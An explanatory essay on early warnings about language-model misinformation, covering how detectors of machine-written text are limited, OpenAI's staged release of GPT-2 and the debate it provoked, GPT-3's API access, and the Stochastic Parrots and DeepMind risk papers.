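# Early Warnings About Machine-Generated Misinformation, and How Well Machine-Written Text Can Be Detected

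## How language models write, and what it means to detect their text

Machine-generated misinformation is false or misleading text written by a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and choosing one. From 2018 onwards, researchers, including some at the companies building these programs, warned that such text would be cheap to produce in bulk. Machine-written text from that period was often repetitive or absurd, which helped readers recognise it. Newer models rarely make those mistakes. Machine writing is getting harder to detect for some detectors and some texts but not for others, although people now commonly say it is getting harder in general. How a model produces a sentence and what a detector has to find help explain why.

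### One token at a time

The pieces of text, called tokens, are usually words or parts of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example "This is preposterous!", which a model might split into six tokens, three of them for "preposterous". A model has a fixed set of tokens, generally between 30,000 and 250,000, and at every step it gives each one a probability.

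*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows how a language model might continue the words "So long and thanks for", in an example simplified to four candidates. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and calculates new probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for all". Repeating this process a few hundred more times produces a news article.

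The probabilities come from training on enormous quantities of existing text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes this process as guessing, checking and updating. The model guesses the next word, and the training software compares the guess with the actual next word, then adjusts the model slightly to make the right word more likely in future.

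Turning a language model's probabilities into text requires a rule for choosing each token. Researchers call this process decoding. The rule might be to take the most likely token every time, to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or something in between, and the choice makes a large difference to how the text reads.

This basic procedure does not check facts. If a sentence breaks off just before the name of the actress who played Rose in *Titanic*, a model will probably supply the right name, because that name is the likely continuation. When a false statement is the likely continuation, the model produces it in equally good prose. Today's chatbots also go through post-training, which uses examples and ratings to give them their writing style, but they still write by choosing tokens.

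### Author, truth and credibility

Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a report does not establish whether it is true, since either can write a false one. The word "fake" blurs this distinction because people use it both for machine-written text and for untrue text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, point out that most experiments with readers offer only the labels "real" and "fake", so a machine's paraphrase of a true story ends up in the same class as a fabrication. In their own experiment, participants used one slider to judge whether a person or a machine had written the text and another to judge whether it was legitimate or fake. The second slider measures how credible readers find the text, which can differ from whether it is true.

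Software has the same problem. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested the detector from Grover, an early model for writing news articles, on two tasks. One was to tell machine text from human text. After training on examples, the detector classified 94 to 95% of the articles correctly, even when the machine had added only one sentence to an article written by a person.

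The detector's other task was to tell true text from false text. The researchers had Grover answer questions about genuine CNN stories, sorted the answers into correct and incorrect ones, and retrained the detector to separate them. Accuracy fell to 71%. Always guessing the more common class would have scored 51%, and a program that looked only at the length of the answer scored 56%, so the detector may have relied partly on length. In a harder version, they falsified *New York Times* articles by deleting one "not" or "no" and inserting another elsewhere, and the detector's accuracy was 53%.

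Schuster and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that a language model's style stays the same whether the sentence is true or false. People's style tends to shift when they lie, and older lie-detection software relied on that shift. A volunteer with access to outside sources clearly outperformed one without, but the comparison involved only two volunteers and about 100 examples, so the size of the gap means little. The models in this experiment are now very old, but I doubt that better ones would make the approach work, because an honest newsroom and a dishonest one could use the same model, and the label "machine-written" would be accurate for both.

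Intent is a further complication because it is seldom visible. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* uses "misinformation" for false information that people share without meaning harm, and "disinformation" for false information that they knowingly share to cause it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an early catalogue of dangers, also distinguishes the two by intent to mislead. EDMO's *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), from a European network that monitors disinformation, says that telling them apart can be "challenging, if not impossible" in many cases.

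Many researchers therefore use "misinformation" for any false or misleading content, whatever the intent, and reserve "disinformation" for content that someone spreads to deceive. The broader term suits machine-written text because a chatbot can produce the same false paragraph through an unnoticed error or because someone deliberately asked for it.

### Why cheap text mattered

Researchers worried that language models would make disinformation cheaper to produce, but at first they disagreed about whether this would happen. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop about GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had announced in 2020. One view was that human labour might still be the more cost-effective way to produce disinformation. Others thought automation would be much cheaper, and the participants agreed that somebody should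 investigate.

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares the cost of human-written and machine-generated short social-media posts for influence operations, which are coordinated, usually covert attempts to shift opinion. The best-documented employer in this field was Russia's Internet Research Agency. According to press reports on the agency and an apparently linked group, workers earned about $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post therefore cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with an expected cost of $0.44. A model could produce one for $0.0006 to $0.024.

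Most operators would not want to publish raw output, so Musser also worked out the cost when a person reviews everything first. Let α be the number of times faster it is to generate and review a post than to write one, and let p be the share of the model's posts that are good enough to use. Wages dwarf the cost of running the model, so the machine saves money roughly when

α > 1/p

If a reviewer works four times as fast as a writer, only one in four of the model's posts needs to be usable for it to break even. The estimated saving on writing reached 70% for a highly reliable model. But an operation also needs fake accounts and ways of reaching an audience, and for some operations those may cost more than the writing.

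Whole articles are now cheap to generate as well. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a misleading article cost between about 0.1 and 4 cents to write, depending on which of seven recent models wrote it. Fact-checking one with an AI agent that could search the web cost about 15 to 22 cents. On average, checking cost twelve times as much as writing. The comparison leaves out human fact-checkers, and including them would presumably widen the gap.

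Low cost also lets an operator afford more versions of a message. Investigators have often discovered campaigns because the same text was copied and pasted under many names. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a report that grew out of a 2021 workshop with 30 specialists, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected models to remove that clue by wording the message differently each time. They also predicted that lower costs would draw in more propagandists. Copied text is a clue whether or not any single post sounds like a machine, so a campaign of varied posts could be harder to find even if each post were no more convincing than before.

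Propagandists who write for a foreign audience often lack its idiom or cultural knowledge, and Goldstein and colleagues thought a model could supply some of what they lacked. They added that a model writes best in languages that are well represented in its training data. By mid-2022 companies had built large models specifically for Chinese, Korean and Russian, so propagandists were not limited to English, but speakers of small languages were less likely targets.

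### Counting a detector's mistakes

The simplest measure of a detector is accuracy, the share of documents it labels correctly. If half the documents are machine-written, guessing by coin toss is right about 50% of the time, which is what researchers usually mean by "chance". Accuracy becomes misleading when the mix is uneven. If 1% of documents are machine-written, a program that labels everything "human" is 99% accurate but misses every machine-written document.

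Two other numbers avoid this problem. The true-positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it labels machine-written. *AEyeDE* (2026), which presents a new detector, treats the false-positive rate as critical in universities and forensic work, where a false positive means falsely accusing someone.

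The two rates pull against each other. Software typically gives each text a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a flag. A stricter threshold accuses fewer human writers and lets more machine text through. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out why no amount of cleverness removes the conflict entirely. Imagine knowing exactly how probable every possible text is from a human source and from a machine source. Call the distance between those two sets of probabilities TV, for total variation: 0 if they are identical, 1 if no text could come from both. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the lowest average error that any detector can reach is

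½ × (1 − TV)

An average error of 5% thus requires a TV of at least 0.9. If machine writing becomes more like human writing, TV shrinks and the best possible detector becomes less accurate. Nobody can measure TV for real prose, and there is no single "human" way of writing to measure it against, so the formula shows that a limit exists but can't be used to calculate it. A longer text can also give the detector more evidence.

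Most of the documents that a good detector flags can still be human-written. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are machine-written. A detector with a true-positive rate of 95% flags 950 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 human-written documents. Only about 16% of the 5,900 flagged documents are machine-written. The table shows results for other assumptions, with the true-positive rate kept at 95%.

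| Machine-written documents in 100,000 | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 950 | about 10 | 99% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

When machine text is rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the true-positive rate. If a detector caught only half of the 1,000 machine-written documents but had a false-positive rate of 0.01%, 98% of its flags would still be correct. The bottom row uses the same detector as the top row, and its flags are trustworthy only because machine text is common there. Because of this base-rate problem, nobody can interpret a flag without some idea of how much of the text is machine-written.

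It also means that a result of "98% AI-generated" might be, as Schnell notes, a rescaled score or an estimate of the share of sentences that look machine-made, rather than a 98% chance that a machine wrote the text.

A detector's false-positive rate depends on the kind of human writing it is tested on, and its miss rate depends on which model wrote the machine text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used thresholds that gave a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark collections of human text, and found higher rates on ordinary web pages, although its method somewhat overstates them. An error rate from one test may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another.

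All of this applies to people as much as to programs. Ordinary readers judge a text by the impression it makes. Readers who have seen a lot of machine writing, often because they use language models in their own work, may have learned what to look for. Software looks for statistical patterns that both groups may miss.

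## Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive text. AI researchers normally published their models, so the decision started an argument about whether the danger was real and whether withholding the model would reduce it. The reasoning behind the decision went back at least a year.

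### The 2018 forecast

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) tried to forecast how people might misuse AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Three of its 26 authors, Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. The lead author, Miles Brundage, was then at Oxford and joined OpenAI in time to take part in the decision about GPT-2.

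*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2018, gave automated writing little space beside hacking, drones and forged video. It suggested that programs might eventually write and publish fake news stories, much as they already produced routine financial and sports reports. Campaigns could send each voter in a swing district a personal message. In a "denial-of-information" attack, bots would flood a channel with so much false or merely distracting material that people would struggle to find anything real, even if the text convinced no one.

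The argument behind these examples was that software could ease a trade-off between how many people an attack reaches and how well it works. An ordinary phishing email, which tries to trick people into giving up passwords or money, goes to thousands of people in the same crude form. It costs almost nothing to send, but few people fall for it. In spear phishing, the attacker researches one person's job and contacts and writes a message to fit, which works better but takes skilled labour. If software did the research and the writing, an attacker could send thousands of personalised messages, perhaps without speaking the victims' language.

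There was little evidence that this would work with text. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a program that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests, and many targets clicked the links. Brundage and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how much political bots changed opinions and pointed out that propaganda can be effective without AI.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, suggested ways to keep dangerous tools from attackers. Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, delay publication, or share the result only with organisations they trusted. Under "central access licensing", customers would use a model on the provider's computers without receiving a copy. According to the report, secrecy would probably not stop well-funded attackers, who could steal the code, but a mixture of measures could reduce the risk from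 less capable ones. It also warned against citing misuse to justify secrecy when the real motive was competition.

### The announcement of 14 February 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, the company used only those that people had linked to on the discussion site Reddit in posts with a score of at least three. The method was much the same as for GPT-2's predecessor, GPT, but with more than ten times the parameters and training data.

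OpenAI showed hand-picked samples that stayed coherent for a page or more. It said that a good sample took a few tries, that about half the attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that GPT-2 had faults such as repetition. Users could also steer the output. After fine-tuning, or further training, on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write a review for a chosen product category and star rating. Even without fine-tuning, a prompt in the style of a news report made the output more likely to read like news.

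OpenAI listed four possible malicious uses: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. Its central argument was that the GPT-2 results, together with progress in fake images, audio and video, implied that faking content and running disinformation campaigns would become cheaper. OpenAI did not estimate the saving, and Musser's comparison of human and machine costs did not appear until 2023.

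OpenAI withheld the full model's weights (the trained values of its parameters), the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, the code for producing text, and a version of the model about 8% of the full size. It said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and called the decision an experiment. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would gain time to discuss what to publish.

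Clark (2019) later explained OpenAI's uncertainty to Congress in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*. Staff had become worried while trying out prompts, but they did not know how to gather evidence about the threat systematically or weigh the threat against the model's value to science. They chose caution based on informal tests and their own judgement.

### The objections

Many academic researchers complained that GPT-2 was only a larger version of an existing model, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract attention. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, thought the first complaint missed the point, because people outside the field were astonished and had only just begun to take the risk seriously. He also thought the case for release had received too little careful attention.

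Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, first estimated what it would cost someone else to build the model. OpenAI had trained the original GPT on eight graphics processors for a month, so a model with ten times as many parameters would need about 80 processors to finish in the same time. Renting ten eight-processor servers at $7.34 an hour each would cost a little over $50,000 for the month, and Howard doubled that to allow for trial and error. Someone prepared to wait ten months could buy eight processors and train the model for around $20,000.

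Withholding the model would give people at least a couple of months to prepare, which Howard thought was worthwhile. Computer-security researchers customarily warn those affected by a flaw before they publish the details. But secrecy would stop only people who could not spend about $100,000 to build their own model. Howard thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government, which could easily afford that. Meanwhile, the people it targeted would have no model to help them study the text or learn to detect it. Howard expected malicious use whether or not OpenAI published the model, and he said of whether it should, "Frankly, I don't know."

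The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also left that question open but thought OpenAI had handled the matter poorly. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement while academics had no access, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. Outsiders could not check how capable the model was. OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list of dangers, with no rigorous assessment of the risks. EFF also feared that if OpenAI made secrecy respectable, other companies might stop publishing their work openly. Less than six months earlier, Google had released its own language model, BERT, in full, and other researchers were already building on it.

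EFF particularly disliked OpenAI's description of its decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where a researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor fixes it, and the details then become public. EFF pointed out that no vendor can fix society's vulnerability to fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for publishing. It argued that waiting would only give powerful institutions time to build the technology while everyone else remained ignorant of it. Howard and EFF agreed that others would soon catch up, so much of their disagreement was about what people could usefully do in the meantime. OpenAI later answered that researchers could work on countermeasures and the public could learn to be a little more skeptical of what it read.

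The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity was harder to settle. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, conceded much of it in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. Lowe noted that OpenAI had courted journalists and that, as a non-profit, it could expect publicity to bring in donations. Lowe answered "we don't" to the question of how anyone could know that influence and money were not the main motive. Lowe believed OpenAI's account because many of the people involved were friends or acquaintances, but this gives little reassurance to readers who have never met them.

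Lowe's other argument, which did not depend on anybody's motives, was that a freely available program that wrote unlimited text of human quality would let people who could not hire thousands of writers run large disinformation campaigns. It would also let governments enlarge the campaigns they already ran. People are influenced by how many others seem to share an opinion, so volume matters even when the individual posts are poor. Lowe thought it was hard to say whether GPT-2 was good enough to justify the caution, but that researchers would eventually build something that was, and needed to agree on what to do before then.

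The AI magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accepted that misuse was a legitimate concern but still called for the model's release. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Fortune (2025) still recalled the suspicion that the decision was a "publicity stunt" when it reported that Brundage, by then a former OpenAI employee, had accused the company of rewriting its safety history.

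### Staged release and the research partners

In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release" and published a second, larger version of GPT-2. It planned to release a family of models in order of size, with time between releases to see what people did with them. Larger models generally wrote more coherently, so experience with a small one could give some warning about the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, describes what OpenAI published at each step. The table uses the report's corrected model sizes; OpenAI had at first given the three smaller ones as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

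| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the newly released model | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a model-sharing agreement for others to adapt |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

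When OpenAI released the May model, it argued that the risk was substantially lower than for the full version and that many groups could already train something similar. Critics had been citing the second point as a reason not to withhold GPT-2 at all.

OpenAI also gave four outside institutions access to its larger models. Cornell University studied how easily readers fall for machine-written disinformation. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied how detectable the output remained after a model was fine-tuned on specialised texts, and whether detection methods for one language model would work for another.

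This partly met EFF's request for academic access, but on OpenAI's terms. Each partner signed a legal agreement after what Solaiman and colleagues describe as extensive negotiation. Partners had to report on their progress every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. They needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds.

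The Middlebury researchers produced the most concrete evidence of danger. They collected manifestos, speeches and other writings from four extremist traditions (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. Each copy generated about 50 passages on the greatest danger facing the world. The passages took on the vocabulary of their source texts, and when software sorted them by topic, they formed clear clusters by ideology.

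The output sometimes contradicted the ideology it was meant to imitate. In one passage, the white supremacist model produced several lines urging the left to destroy Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos had described hostile views in order to rebut them. The experiment showed that a small team could make GPT-2 imitate extremist writing, but it did not measure whether such text would persuade anyone. A survey on whether readers could tell it from real extremist writing was still being planned.

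Between the May and August releases, on 13 June, Clark, OpenAI's policy director, testified before the House Intelligence Committee at a hearing on manipulated media and "deep fakes". Clark said that the problem was going to get worse and that few technical remedies would work on their own. OpenAI's control over what GPT-2 wrote was still "fairly light", but Clark expected that to improve. Clark recommended combining detectors with information about the accounts that post material, and having social media platforms label content whose origin they could not establish. Clark also warned that AI usually advances faster than governments respond, and asked for better ways of measuring it.

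### Other groups build the same thing

Some developers followed OpenAI's example. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially withheld the largest versions of Grover, their news-writing model. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its internal models. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released its text generator only in a size equivalent to the GPT-2 models already available.

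Other groups reproduced GPT-2 anyway, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. By then, the chipmaker Nvidia had also trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy in August, partly to prove that it could be done.

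Critics took this as evidence that withholding the model had been pointless. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned the "fanfare". Clark replied that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed.

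The delay lasted about six months, from February until the Brown model appeared. That was longer than the couple of months Howard had given as a minimum, and OpenAI had said from the start that it was only trying to gain time. But the students and companies that replicated GPT-2 had no wish to do harm, and a state that wanted the technology could have worked just as fast in secret.

Staged release had mixed success as a precedent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists it among the established ways to publish a model, but also gives an example of it failing. In 2022, Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

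### Why OpenAI published the full model

OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter model in November 2019. Other developers had already published larger ones, but OpenAI said it was completing its staged release partly to give the field an example of one. It also wanted to help people detect GPT-2's output. Programmers and writers had found good uses for the smaller versions, such as completing code and correcting grammar. Cornell's surveys suggested that readers found text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the version already public.

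In August, OpenAI said that research on how convincing readers found machine-written text, including Cornell's, had made it more cautious about releasing models. In November, a later Cornell result made it more willing. The two positions are compatible because by November OpenAI was asking how much harm the final release would add to that of the models already released. Judging each stage this way makes each release easier to justify than a single large one would have been, even if the total risk is the same.

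The reason that drew the most attention was that the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". How much this showed depended on where the company had looked. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. Those in the lowest tier had little of either and might be ideologues or merely curious. Those in the middle tier could program well enough to build a tool for spamming websites. The top tier consisted of "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored ones.

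OpenAI's researchers watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly in response to press coverage, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding. Later discussion turned to spam and phishing, but nobody seemed to have written any code for it.

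That was reasonable evidence about groups in the two lower tiers, who often plan in public. State-backed groups do not, and OpenAI said it could not rule out work by them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release mainly affected the low and middle tiers, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues had predicted in 2018 for restrictions on code. Howard's foreign government was in the top tier, which was the hardest for OpenAI to monitor and the least affected by withholding the model.

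Solaiman and colleagues also conceded that withholding the full model was no longer useful. OpenAI had described the method and released smaller versions, so a motivated group could build the full model itself. In a later submission to a US government agency, OpenAI explained the final release more simply, saying it had not observed significant misuse.

Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price of training a comparable model at about $20, compared with Howard's figure of $100,000. Clark, who had by then moved to the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the episode that year and compared it to financial markets, where a trader can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

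### GPT-3 and access through a service

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers described its ability to write paragraphs that readers struggled to tell from human work as "a concerning milestone". Their list of possible abuses had grown to include fraudulent academic essays and manipulation of legal and governmental processes, as well as misinformation, spam and phishing. They argued that many of these activities required people who could write well enough, and that a good model would remove that obstacle.

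OpenAI considered the same range of actors as before, from amateurs to state-sponsored groups. On the forums, it found fewer experiments since the first burst of interest in GPT-2, and no successful deployments. This time it also asked professional threat analysts about groups that do not plan in the open. The analysts had noticed no discernible change in the kinds of operation that might benefit from language models. They thought such groups might not consider the models worth a large investment, since nobody had convincingly shown that the models wrote significantly better than existing methods, and ways of controlling their output were at an early stage.

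Malicious use was limited mainly by the models' unreliability. Even if a bot wrote nonsense only 1% of the time, a person would need to check its posts, which would limit how far an operation could grow. Musser's later calculation included the cost of this checking. OpenAI's researchers expected models to eventually become consistent and controllable enough to interest malicious groups much more.

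OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. It announced instead that approved customers could send text to the model and receive a continuation through an API, which lets one program communicate with another (OpenAI, 2020). Brundage and colleagues had suggested much the same arrangement two years earlier, calling it central access licensing. OpenAI gave three reasons for its decision: selling access would help pay for its research, few organisations could run such large models themselves, and the company could respond to misuse of the API but could do little about a model that people had already downloaded.

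Customers had to pass a review before their applications went live. OpenAI asked who the users would be, how the customer planned to deal with misuse and how open-ended the application was. It saw an especially high risk in tools that let anyone produce large amounts of text from any prompt, and preferred products that limited the length or topic of the output or kept a person involved. It said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

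An API gives the provider far more control than staged release, which ends with the model public. It also gives the provider something to sell, and OpenAI listed that reason first. People who suspected OpenAI's motives in 2019 therefore had more reason to in 2020, although a commercial motive does not make the safety argument wrong. The control covers only the provider's own models, so it works only if nobody else publishes one as good. The provider also has to catch abuses it did not foresee. After running its API for about two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most".

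## What ethics researchers at Google and DeepMind warned of before ChatGPT

OpenAI worried mainly about deliberate deception. In 2021, researchers at Google and its sister company DeepMind gave more attention to the danger that a language model could mislead readers even when nobody intended it to. Both groups published their warnings before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much wider public began using language models. Misinformation was only a small part of the Google paper, which became famous largely because both leaders of the company's Ethical AI team lost their jobs in the conflict around it.

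### Why readers find meaning in generated text

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed the known problems of large language models and ran no experiments. Emily Bender was a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team at Google.

Bender and colleagues argued that generated text can mislead because of how people read. To understand a sentence, people work out what the speaker believes and intends, and what knowledge they share with the speaker. They do the same with a stranger's writing, forming a rough picture of the writer. Generated text has no such speaker, but readers interpret it the same way and so find a meaning that nobody put there. Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it joins sequences of words according to probability,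 "without any reference to meaning".

The illusion is stronger when the text is coherent. Older models chose each word based on only the few words before it, while GPT-3 could stay on topic for paragraphs. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, from the Middlebury centre that had earlier tested GPT-2, prompted GPT-3 with a question about the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The model produced a detailed biography of the group's leader, with a year of birth and a list of military commands. Bender and colleagues cited the biography as an example of apparent coherence, not of accuracy.

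They were also concerned that generated text can enter a conversation with nobody answerable for whether it is true, even when the model has been steered towards a topic or style. A person or newspaper that makes a false statement can be held to account for it.

People who do not care about the truth could use language models to produce a lot of text on a particular subject. Bender and colleagues mentioned services that write students' term papers and a GPT-3 bot that had posted on Reddit. Their most serious example came from McGuffie and Newhouse, who had shown that GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist. Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with such posts, so that potential recruits would think many people there shared their views. In 2019, Lowe had made a similar point about the volume of text.

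Fluent text can also do harm when no one means to deceive. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Bender and colleagues feared that more coherent translations of longer passages would remove the oddities that alert readers to a mistake.

Whether language models lack all understanding is disputed, and the paper's phrase "haphazardly stitching" words together is a poor description of what recent models can do. But the warning about readers depends only on whether people trust fluent text more than they should.

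### How much of the paper concerned misinformation

Very little of the paper is about misinformation. Three of its main sections cover the environmental and financial costs of training, bias in the training data, and the claim that large models draw researchers away from better approaches. The section on harms contains the argument about readers, but more of it is about stereotypes and abusive language than about falsehood. Only one paragraph covers deliberate misuse. The words "misinformation" and "disinformation" do not appear in the main text.

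As part of their argument about bias, Bender and colleagues noted that GPT-2's training data included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites. They also asked whether developers could build models that watermark their output with a hidden statistical pattern, which would make it detectable, but they did not pursue the idea.

Press coverage may have made misinformation seem more central to the paper than it was. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, which summarized a draft, illustrated the danger with false claims about an election or covid-19. Neither example is in the published version. The University of Washington's announcement, *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (UW News, 2021), led with racism and environmental damage.

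### The dispute at Google

Gebru and Bender started work on the paper in September 2020. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Gebru told Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, about the draft in October, and that Dean expected to learn from it. Mitchell thought it would come across as boring.

In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a list of objections to read aloud but not hand over. By Gebru's account, the objections included claims that the paper was too bleak and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems.

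Gebru offered to remove her name from the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and adopted a more transparent process. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after giving her team time to adjust. She also emailed an internal list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they achieved nothing. Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, saying parts of the second email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

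Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published Gebru's email and Dean's reply to staff. Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but that the authors had shared theirs a day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. He also said the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before writing it. She said those staff had done nothing in two months except ask for updates.

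These accounts are partly about different things, since telling colleagues about a paper is not the same as submitting it for formal review. Dean's complaint about missing research is weaker, because the draft had 128 references and mentioned work on smaller, cheaper models, though it argued that such efforts fell short, according to MIT Technology Review. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference accepted the paper.

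Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quoted the company as saying she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data. A source told Axios that Mitchell had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination. Simonite's sources inside Google described a script that retrieved Mitchell's own notes about such incidents from her work email. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. In Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), she said the team was "being increasingly punished" for the trauma Gebru's firing had caused.

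Google completed an internal investigation of Gebru's exit but did not release the findings. Dean apologised for not handling her exit more sensitively. The published paper lists four of its seven authors, one as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to its acknowledgments, an employer had made some authors remove their names.

None of this shows that Google tried to hide a warning about misinformation. Dean's stated objections concerned energy use and bias, and Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper or why. One employee with experience of Google's review process said research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising, and Google was already using a language model in search.

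### DeepMind's two kinds of risk

DeepMind's researchers treated accidental falsehood and deliberate deception as separate problems. Laura Weidinger and 22 co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, finished *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* in the summer of 2021 and published it that December. It sets out 21 risks in six groups and labels each "observed" or "anticipated". It lists false or misleading answers as an observed risk and cheaper disinformation as an anticipated one.

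Weidinger and colleagues explained why cleaner training data would not guarantee that the sentences a language model rates as likely are true. The web is full of jokes, novels, mistakes and lies, but even a model trained only on true sentences could combine them into a false one. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" might rate "Leila owns a cat" as quite likely. True and false sentences can also look almost the same, as with "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly", and an experiment had found that two older models could not reliably tell such pairs apart. Other sentences, such as "Obama is president", are true only at certain times. The researchers concluded that making models larger would not fully solve the problem.

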